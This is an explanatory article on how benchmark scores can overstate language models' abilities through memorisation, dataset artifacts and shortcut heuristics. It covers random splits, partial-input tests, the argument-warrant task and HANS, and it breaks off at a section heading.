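# Behavioural tests of language models and the problem of memorised or shortcut answers

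## Test accuracy, shortcuts and memorised answers

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to predict or produce more text. Researchers and companies use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare language models. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A high score is good evidence that the model will do well on similar questions, but weaker evidence that it has the ability the benchmark is named after. The model may instead have recalled examples from its training, or relied on a surface pattern that happens to go with the right answer. Behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs, try to distinguish these possibilities by using inputs for which recall, surface patterns and real ability lead to different answers.

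### Training, fine-tuning and the random split

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Developers usually train a language model in more than one round. The first round, by far the largest, uses general text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. Many of the early experiments used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. A researcher who wanted BERT to recognise favourable reviews would fine-tune it on thousands of sentences labelled positive or negative.

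Researchers need examples the model was not trained on to learn whether it works on new sentences. They normally shuffle the labelled examples, set aside a fixed fraction, train the model on the rest, and then measure the share of the set-aside examples it answers correctly. This share is the held-out accuracy. It reveals when a model has only memorised its training sentences, provided that the test sentences are different.

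Shuffling one collection of data and splitting it into training and test sets weakens the test, because any regularities in the collection will appear in both sets. If unhappy reviewers in the collection tend to write longer reviews, length predicts the label in both sets, and a model that learns to use length will be more accurate on both.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned where stars appear but nothing useful about their shape. The researchers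 add that no network could have inferred from those training pictures whether it was meant to classify by shape or by position.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that a random split may put sentences from the same document in both the training and test data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) measured how much random splits overstate a model's performance. For seven language tasks, they compared the score on a random split with the score on fresh samples from similar sources, such as tweets from the following day or headlines from the following year. The fresh samples gave worse results on all seven, and the gap was widest on a task that asks whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. Under a random split, a classifier built on BERT made about 80% fewer errors on this task than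 random guessing would. On sentences from another collection of books, it made 45% fewer. That gap may partly reflect differences between the collections, since the original is largely recent self-published fiction and the new one is mostly older books.

A researcher can also deliberately split the data so that the training and test sets differ. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, did this with SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Their classifier scored 89.3% on a random split. When they reserved the sentences farthest from the centre of the data for the test, the score dropped by 29.1 points, to about 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%. In another of their splits, sentences averaged 7.2 words in training and 15.3 in the test, yet accuracy did not fall. A test set that differs from the training data is therefore not always harder, but accuracy falls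 when the difference affects something the model relies on.

### Four tasks

Most of the experiments use one of four tasks:

- Sentiment analysis asks whether a text expresses a positive, negative or neutral opinion. "This was a good flight" is positive.
- Natural language inference (NLI) asks whether a first sentence, the premise, implies, contradicts or leaves open a second, the hypothesis. "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies "Sweat built up upon his face."
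- Duplicate-question detection asks whether two questions want the same information. "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" do not.
- Question answering asks for an answer, either from a passage supplied with the question or from what the model has learned. Given "Mary is smarter than John", the answer to "Who is the smartest kid?" is Mary.

The NLI pair is from Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, and the other examples are from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*.

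### Three ways to a right answer

Memorisation means answering by recalling particular training examples or their near-duplicates. A shortcut is a rule based on surface features that often gives the right answer in a dataset but is not a valid way to do the task. A model may instead apply a rule that carries over to new cases, including cases unlike those in the dataset.

An invented example shows how three models can earn the same score in different ways. An airline collects short reviews and splits them at random into training and test sets. The reviews are repetitive, so every test review has a near-copy in the training set. The word "great" appears in almost all the favourable training reviews and in only one unfavourable one, "Anything but a great trip." The first model finds the training review closest in wording and outputs its label, or outputs "negative" if nothing comes close. The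 second outputs "positive" whenever a review contains the word "great" and "negative" otherwise. The third works out what the writer thought of the flight.

| Review | Correct label | Recall of training reviews | Keyword "great" | Writer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random test set* | | | | |
| The crew was great. | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Great food on the way out. | positive | positive | positive | positive |
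| The seat was broken. | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| We waited three hours. | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| *Chosen afterwards* | | | | |
| The lounge had great coffee. | positive | negative (wrong) | positive | positive |
| The crew was not great. | negative | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) | negative |
| Anything but a great trip. | negative | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |

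Each model scores 100% on the random test set, so that score cannot distinguish them. The three sentences chosen afterwards can, because each model has a different pattern of errors on them. The recall model gets the coffee sentence wrong because the training set contains nothing like it, while the keyword model gets it right. The sentence about the trip is in the training set, so the recall model answers correctly, but the keyword model does not.

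Memorisation and shortcuts also need different remedies. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish rules that fit only the training examples from shortcuts, which also work on new examples from the same source but fail on data that differ systematically. Pure recall would normally be the first kind, and held-out accuracy would expose it. In the airline example, held-out accuracy does not expose it because the test set contains near-copies of training examples. If the airline deleted them, the recalling model's accuracy would collapse, but the keyword model's would be just as high as before.

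Unlike these three models, a real model can recall some answers, use a keyword for others and handle the rest properly. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what the task is supposed to be, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Looking for "great" is a sound way to predict the labels in the airline's collection, and is a shortcut only because the airline wants to know what its customers think. The fault may lie with whoever collected the reviews, because the training data contained almost nothing to rule the keyword out, but the airline would still get wrong answers.

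### Understanding, and tests from the outside

Researchers in this field use "understanding" loosely. Here it means correct behaviour across the variations that a task's definition covers. Sentiment analysis, for example, covers negated sentences and sentences with unfamiliar nouns, so a model that understands the task labels those correctly too. This does not imply that the model is conscious or has experiences. A model can also understand a task partially. It might handle unfamiliar nouns but fail on negation.

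In 2024, Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues applied a standard of this kind to six language models. According to Ananya, the researchers first kept only the NLI examples that a model had answered correctly. They then had another model reword the hypotheses slightly, and kept the rewordings that both human evaluators and the model judged equivalent to the originals. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" might become "The sweat had built up on his face." A model that understood the task would have kept its answers. On examples from datasets outside their training, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions, sometimes from "implies" to "contradicts". Ordinary accuracy scores could not have revealed this problem, because the models had answered all the original examples correctly.

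Software engineers have long used behavioural testing, also called black-box testing, in which the tester feeds inputs to a program and checks the outputs without looking at the code. Ribeiro and colleagues trace the idea to a 1995 work by Boris Beizer. They brought it to language models with CheckList, a method for building suites of such tests. The approach suits language models because their inner workings are hard to read and because many companies sell access to a model without releasing it. A tester can also give the same inputs to any two models, however differently their developers built them.

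Behavioural tests show only what a model did. The tester has to infer the cause from the pattern of errors, as in the airline table, and a different cause may fit the same pattern. Success is also harder to interpret than failure. One clear error refutes the claim that a model handles negation reliably, but a hundred correct answers don't rule out an error on an untested sentence.

### The case for benchmarks

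Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, accepts nearly every complaint about benchmarks but still defends them, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the complaints, including that researchers end up with models that exploit quirks of the data, and that scores then give a skewed picture of what the models can do. Hardt replies that the field advanced regardless, and that someone ought to explain how. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his current view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

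In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt writes that models' accuracy scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but their ranking often does. Image classifiers that did better on ImageNet, the leading image benchmark of the 2010s, generally did better on other datasets too. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. When they trained the main designs of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. A developer can therefore use a benchmark to find the better of two designs even when its scores are badly wrong about how good either one is.

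Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has already seen. The text may include the test questions themselves, which is called contamination, or many similar ones. A worse model may then score higher than a better one because it had more preparation. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific examples before the test, so that all of them have the same preparation.

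Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. The extra fine-tuning raised the average agreement from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved it for 274 of the 276 pairs. This strongly supports the idea that uneven preparation makes benchmarks rank models differently. However, the study covers only models of at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and the method needs a training set for each benchmark. It also measures what a model could do after adaptation, whereas chatbot users get the model as it is.

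In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) removed the need for a training set. They trained each model on one example from the benchmark, then applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the remaining questions before scoring it. On reasoning tasks, most of the gap between specially trained models and their base models disappeared. They concluded that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task.

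*Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend money to inflate their scores. Under current practice the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice, so developers may keep chasing small improvements indefinitely. If the benchmark's designer first tunes every model equally, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by underlying quality. The proof depends on the strong assumption that each model has a single underlying quality to rank by.

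Equal preparation makes the comparison fairer but does little about shortcuts. If a training set contains a misleading keyword, fine-tuning every model on that set gives them all the same chance to learn it. Rankings can also change with the test data. Søgaard and colleagues tested a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with and without one of its components. The full version scored higher on random splits (0.962 to 0.952), but the reduced version scored higher on text from a different news source (0.930 to 0.927). The second difference was small but statistically significant.

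## Argument comprehension tested with the argument removed

Researchers use partial-input tests to find out whether a dataset contains misleading keywords. These tests remove information needed for the task and check whether a model still scores above chance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual steps. The tester cuts every training and test example down to a chosen part of the input, trains a new model on the shortened training set, and scores it on the shortened test set. If the new model does well, the dataset can be solved, at least in part, without doing the task.

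### Inference without the premise

An NLI label describes how two sentences are related, so nobody should be able to work it out from one of them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, an off-the-shelf program that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. On SNLI, a large dataset whose premises are photo captions, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers many genres of text, it scored 53.9% on genres included in its training data and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

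The cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay, saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They seem to have used shortcuts. For a true sentence they made the premise vaguer, so that a dog became an "animal" and a guitar an "instrument". For a sentence that might be true they added a detail or a motive, with words like "tall", "favorite" and "because". For a false one they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photo were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a cue. The sentences that might be true had a median of nine words, while 60% of the definitely true ones had seven or fewer.

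Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts and suspect that the instructions to annotators encouraged some of them. The SNLI guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and offered "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with true hypotheses in the dataset.

The researchers next sorted the test questions into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. They then tested three NLI models trained on premises and hypotheses together. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues infer that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap suggests this, but questions with a cue may also be easier for legitimate reasons, because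 "sleeping" really does contradict "running". A dataset's makers also cannot simply delete the easy questions, because removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

### Choosing a warrant

A year later, Niven and Kao applied the same idea to a task that seemed much harder to solve with shortcuts. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the dataset, which was built from readers' comments on New York Times debate pages. Each of its 1,970 items contains a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the assumption, usually unstated, that connects a reason to a claim. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" relies on the warrant that it is bad to get wet. The model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim, rather than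 the one that makes it support the opposite claim.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give this example:

- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Correct warrant: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Wrong warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google.

If every rival sent its users back to Google, people would have no real choice, and the claim would fail. To see this, a reader must know that Google is a search engine and understand how consumer choice bears on monopoly.

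Guessing gives 50% on the task, and only one system in a 2018 competition scored above 60%. Niven and Kao fine-tuned the large version of BERT on the 1,210 training items, and its best run scored 77.0% on the 444 test items. Habernal and colleagues' 173 human participants averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in argument averaged 90.9%. Niven and Kao compare BERT's score with the 79.8% average, but they describe it as the average for people without training in argument, although some of the 173 had such training.

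### Counting the word "not"

Niven and Kao doubted that BERT could know enough about the world to do this well, and looked for words in the warrants that gave the answer away. They defined three quantities for any such cue:

- Applicability, α, is the number of items in which one warrant contains the cue and the other does not.
- Productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct: π = (correct cases) / α.
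- Coverage, ξ, is the share of all n items to which the cue applies: ξ = α / n.

With two warrants to choose from, a cue is useful if its productivity is above one half. The strongest single-word cue was "not". Over the whole dataset its coverage was 0.64 and its productivity 0.61. Suppose a program picks the warrant with "not" wherever it can, and guesses elsewhere. In every 100 items, the rule applies to 64 and gets about 39 of them right. Guessing gets another 18 of the remaining 36, for a total of 57%. In general:

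accuracy = ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 1/2 + ξ(π − 1/2)

The last column below applies this formula to Niven and Kao's figures.

| Part of the dataset | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

"Not" is therefore a good cue in training, but on the test set it adds less than two points to guessing, so it cannot explain a score of 77%. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot". They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, which suggests that BERT had learned when to ignore the word.

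The way the dataset was made may explain the cue. Workers first wrote the wrong warrant, then changed it as little as possible to produce the correct one. Adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence, though workers sometimes removed a negation instead, changing "most house cats don't face enemies" to "most house cats face enemies". Habernal and colleagues had guessed that this editing would leave the correct warrant slightly awkward, so they tested a program that chose whichever warrant was less probable as English. It scored 61.7% on the validation items but exactly 50% on the test items.

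The word "not" is also a cue in a task where a model picks one of three explanations for why a statement makes no sense. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reports that this cue applies to 40% of the questions, and that choosing the option with "not" is right on 59% of those. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

### Warrants without an argument

Niven and Kao then retrained BERT on shortened items. One version contained only the two warrants, another contained the warrants and the reason, and a third contained the warrants and the claim. They trained BERT with 20 different random seeds, which set the random choices made in training.

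| What BERT saw | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, claim and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

With the warrants alone, BERT's best run still reached 71.2%, six points below its best run with the full argument. Restoring only the reason raised the best score by four points, and restoring only the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to account for the gap, and conclude that cues explain all of BERT's performance.

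This last step is weak. The gains of four and two points are only 17 and 9 questions out of 444, and they come from the luckiest runs of separately trained models. There is no reason such gains should add up to the benefit of giving a model the reason and claim together. Typical runs do not fit the sum at all, since BERT's median accuracy fell by ten points when the reason was added to the warrants, and by 17 when the claim was added instead.

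The averages are also flawed, because five of the 20 runs on complete items failed to train and scored close to chance. The low medians suggest that even more runs failed in the versions with only a reason or only a claim. This is a fair reason to look at the best runs. BERT scored higher on complete items than on warrants alone by 1.5 points when comparing means, 3.7 when comparing medians and 5.8 when comparing best runs. On all three measures, BERT could get most of its advantage over guessing from the warrants alone, but the experiment doesn't show how it gained the last few points.

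Testing BERT with the argument removed also doesn't show which features of the warrants it used. Some correct warrants may simply be more believable than the wrong ones. For example, the correct warrant in one item is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, which is true. A model that preferred true statements would get that item right without relating the warrant to the argument. This would still not be argument comprehension, but it would be different from counting words. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence against this explanation. It tested models without fine-tuning by checking which warrant made the whole argument more probable as text. BERT's large version scored 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. BERT therefore probably learned most of what it used to reach 77% from the 1,210 training items.

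### The mirrored test set

Niven and Kao could build a stronger test from the dataset because the wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim. They could make a second copy of each item by negating the claim and switching the correct answer, while keeping the reason and the warrants the same.

| | Original item | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google | The same |
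| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Correct warrant | Rivals do not redirect to Google | All rivals redirect to Google |
| Choice of the "not" rule | Rivals do not redirect to Google (right) | Rivals do not redirect to Google (wrong) |

Any fixed rule based only on the warrants picks the same one in both copies, so it gets one copy right and the other wrong. This holds for every cue in the warrants, including cues nobody has identified and the believability of a warrant. The productivity of "not" becomes one half, so the formula gives 50% whatever the coverage. A rule that also uses the reason does no better, because the reason is the same in both copies.

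BERT's best run on the combined test set scored 53.3%, with a median of 50.5%. The best of 20 random guessers would be expected to score about 53% on 888 questions, so these scores give no sign that BERT used the claim. This is better evidence than the runs with parts removed, which show what a model can do with the warrants alone. Here BERT had the full argument and still could not tell the two copies apart.

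Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This fairly describes the models they trained, but it leaves open whether BERT could learn the task from better data. They write that they trained on the original items, although the caption to their results mentions a mirrored training set. In a footnote, they add that training on mirrored items raises BERT's performance above chance, which they attribute to patterns that span the claim and the warrant.

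The Google item shows how such a pattern could survive mirroring. A program could choose the warrant with "not" when the claim contains "not", and the other warrant otherwise. It would get both copies right without using any information about monopolies. Mirroring removes every shortcut that ignores the claim, but a model can still learn one that depends on the claim.

Newer models do much better on the original items. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested several without fine-tuning them for the task. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.908 and Qwen3-32b scored 0.876 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the two possible answers equal weight. Four examples are too few to teach a model a weak statistical cue, so such cues do not easily explain these scores. But the dataset has been public since 2018, and the models may have seen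 it in training. *ArgBench* also lists the input as a claim and two warrants, without the reason, which would make the high scores partial-input results themselves. Scores on the mirrored items would be more informative.

### Cues a model could use and cues it does use

A partial-input test trains a separate model, so its result is evidence about the dataset but not direct evidence about any model trained on complete examples. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful test "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a student. If a teacher hides half of every exercise, the student has to rely on whatever clues are left, but the same student might learn the subject properly from complete exercises.

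Researchers took SNLI questions that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. They left the hypothesis and its cues alone. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl was walking an ox through a green field. In the new one, she was riding it in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and get nearly all the rewritten questions wrong.

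RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on much more text, got about 73% of the 300 rewritten questions right, so it had clearly learned to use the premise. But it got only 42% right when the rewrite changed a neutral hypothesis to an implied one. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, which is true only for the other five kinds of change.

These results are compatible with Niven and Kao's. SNLI has about 570,000 examples, while the warrant task has 1,210 training items, and RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI with the premise and 70% without it. Training on SNLI therefore rewards a model for learning more than the cues and provides the data to do so. The model may still use the cues in some cases, which researchers look for with purpose-built sentences such as those in HANS, the subject of the next section.

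A dataset can also contain shortcuts that a partial-input test misses. Feng and colleagues built an extreme example by replacing each premise with the correct label and repeating every hypothesis three times, once with each label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, but a model that sees the premise can score 100% by copying it. The researchers also found a milder version in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the questions the hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

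In one of those questions, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradicts", although a camera has no logical bearing on whether a boy is crying. The most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras. A hypothesis-only test cannot detect a cue like this, because the cue depends partly on a word in the premise.

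The same caution applies to *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture. Two 27-billion-parameter models scored between 21% and 29% when they saw only its hypotheses, and *SEA-NLI* takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But these are F1 scores, and a model that sensibly answered "neutral" every time would score about 17% if the three labels were equally common and weighted equally. A low score is also weak evidence unless the models had first trained on the dataset's hypotheses, since otherwise they had no chance to learn its cues.

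### Hypotheses written by language models

Crowd workers' habits caused the artifacts, but language models also produce artifacts when they write the hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers. They trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the human ones.

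The models had their own patterns, and repeated them more consistently than people do. In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), Proebsting and Poliak report that "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. To contradict a sentence about two women hiking in the wilderness, for example, GPT-4 wrote that they were swimming in a pool. Many of the telltale words came from the examples in the prompt, much as "animals" and "outdoors" had with the crowd workers.

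Some patterns appeared in both human and model-written hypotheses. A classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on those written by GPT-4, higher than its score on new human ones. The researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than for SNLI, so poor labelling does not explain the result. Even when each example is correct, patterns across a dataset can reveal the answers. The three models date from 2023 and the researchers did not filter their output, so the figures may not hold for current models or carefully checked datasets.

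### Training against the cues

Another approach keeps the flawed data and changes the training. A developer first trains a biased model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, and then gives less weight to the examples that are easy for it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) did this on SNLI with a small model of 14 million parameters. Examples on which the biased model had no confidence in any answer counted about five times as much as those on which it was fully confident.

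Accuracy barely changed, falling from 89.3% to 89.1%. The share of questions on which the main model agreed with the biased one fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Mathew interprets this as reduced reliance on artifacts, which is probably right, but it is hard to tell how much reliance is left because even a perfect model would agree with the biased model whenever the biased model was right.

Mathew gives the biased model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure cannot belong to this comparison, because both models would then be right on at least 46.8% of the questions, and so would agree more often than the reported 45%. If the lower figure is correct, a perfect model would agree with the biased one 45.8% of the time, about as often as the retrained model did. We therefore cannot tell from the agreement rate whether the retrained model still uses the shortcut. Mathew's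 behavioural tests are more direct, and the retrained model still made mistakes with negation and numbers in those tests.

This kind of training also depends on the biased model using the right cues. A model given only the hypotheses would not treat the "camera" examples differently, because the word is not in its input.

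## HANS: sentences built to make three shortcuts fail

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot find shortcuts that compare the two sentences of an NLI example, such as answering "implies" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. To test whether trained models use this shortcut, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built sentence pairs for which it gives the wrong answer. They called the collection HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

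### The three shortcuts

Each shortcut is a rule for when to answer "implies":

- Lexical overlap: the premise implies any hypothesis made up of words from the premise.
- Subsequence: the premise implies any unbroken run of its own words.
- Constituent: the premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis | "Implies" is |
|---|---|---|---|
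| Lexical overlap | The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | right |
| | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | wrong |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | right |
| | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | wrong |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | right |
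| | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | wrong |

The constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut, which is itself a special case of lexical overlap. All three work well on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted the training examples that fit each one, with each row below including the rows beneath it:

| Shortcut | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it | Share that support it |
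|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 examples that contradict the overlap shortcut do little to make a model drop it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by adding a second shortcut about negation and keeping the overlap shortcut.

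MultiNLI has 392,702 training examples, so the 261 are less than 0.1% of the total. If the test data has similar proportions, a model that always follows the overlap shortcut loses almost no held-out accuracy.

### Thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from 30 templates, ten for each shortcut. The premise implies the hypothesis in five of each ten but not in the other five. One template pairs "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template produced 1,000 pairs.

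The researchers tried to rule out other reasons for a right or wrong answer. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible. If HANS had paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could have rejected the hypothesis just because books do not read. They also used a verb in a template only if it appears at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each grammatical pattern the template needs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but it would be unfair to expect a model to recognise this if it had never seen a clause after "believed".

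HANS has two labels, implied and not implied, while MultiNLI has three. It is debatable whether "The judge helped the actor" contradicts "The actor helped the judge" or leaves open whether it is true, so McCoy and colleagues counted either answer as "not implied".

### Results for four models

The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical tree of each sentence. The fourth is the smaller, "base" version of BERT.

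| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, implied (average) | Not implied: overlap | Not implied: subsequence | Not implied: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Most scores are under 10% on the pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. A model that picked one of the three MultiNLI labels at random would get two-thirds of these pairs right, because two of the labels count as "not implied". The models instead answered "implies" almost every time, as they would if they were using the shortcuts. BERT's overall score on HANS was about 55%, which is close to what guessing would give, so this pattern is visible only when the results are split by label.

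BERT's errors also varied between templates. It scored 0% on subject–object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 39% on conjunctions, where, for example, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not imply "The actor saw the doctor". A model that always applied the overlap rule would have scored 0% on both, so BERT had learned some exceptions.

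The models' low scores would be weaker evidence of shortcuts if the sentences were confusing or the labels wrong. Three linguists who had not heard of HANS scored 97%, so the labels are sound. The researchers excluded 105 crowd workers for failing simple checks, and the remaining 95 averaged 76%. Workers on the same platform had scored 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too.

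But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on implied pairs (75%) and on the others (77%). Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the models' one-sided errors. If hard sentences pushed readers towards "implies", the workers would have made most of their mistakes on the pairs that were not implied, as the models did. People may still use a shortcut on particular sentences. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

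### The model or its training data

A model might fail on HANS because it cannot represent the difference between two sentences, or because its training did not require it to use that difference. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. BERT does well on tests of subject–verb agreement, which require it to tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed for subject–object swaps but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it.

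The length of training may matter too. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, repeated the BERT experiment with the usual three passes through MultiNLI and got 52% on HANS. They note that training for more than ten passes improves the score significantly. If so, MultiNLI contains enough evidence to weaken the shortcuts, but standard training stops too early for BERT to learn from it.

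To test the effect of the training data, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs, made from the same 30 templates, to the MultiNLI training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM at least 99%, and neither lost accuracy on MultiNLI. DA still got only 26% right on the overlap pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. No training data could have fixed this completely, because DA ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor".

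BERT's perfect score could also mean that it had memorised the templates. The researchers therefore trained the models five more times, each time leaving six templates out of the added data and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Withheld template (example) | Correct answer | MultiNLI only | With other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | not implied | 0% | 100% |
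| Probably the artists saw the authors. / The artists saw the authors. | not implied | 8% | 84% |
| The senators paid in the office danced. / The senators paid in the office. | not implied | 0% | 7% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | implied | 100% | 3% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | implied | 100% | 0% |

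When BERT was trained on other templates but not the one being tested, its accuracy on non-implied pairs rose from 12% to 56%, averaged over all the templates, but its accuracy on implied pairs fell from 97% to 73%. The combined score rose only from 55% to 64%, far short of the 100% BERT reached after training on every template. BERT learned something that carried over to new sentence types, but much of the change came from answering "implies" less often.

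The passive sentences in the last row show how this could happen. The added data still included passive premises with hypotheses they did not imply. BERT may have learned a new shortcut from these, rejecting any hypothesis paired with a passive premise.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

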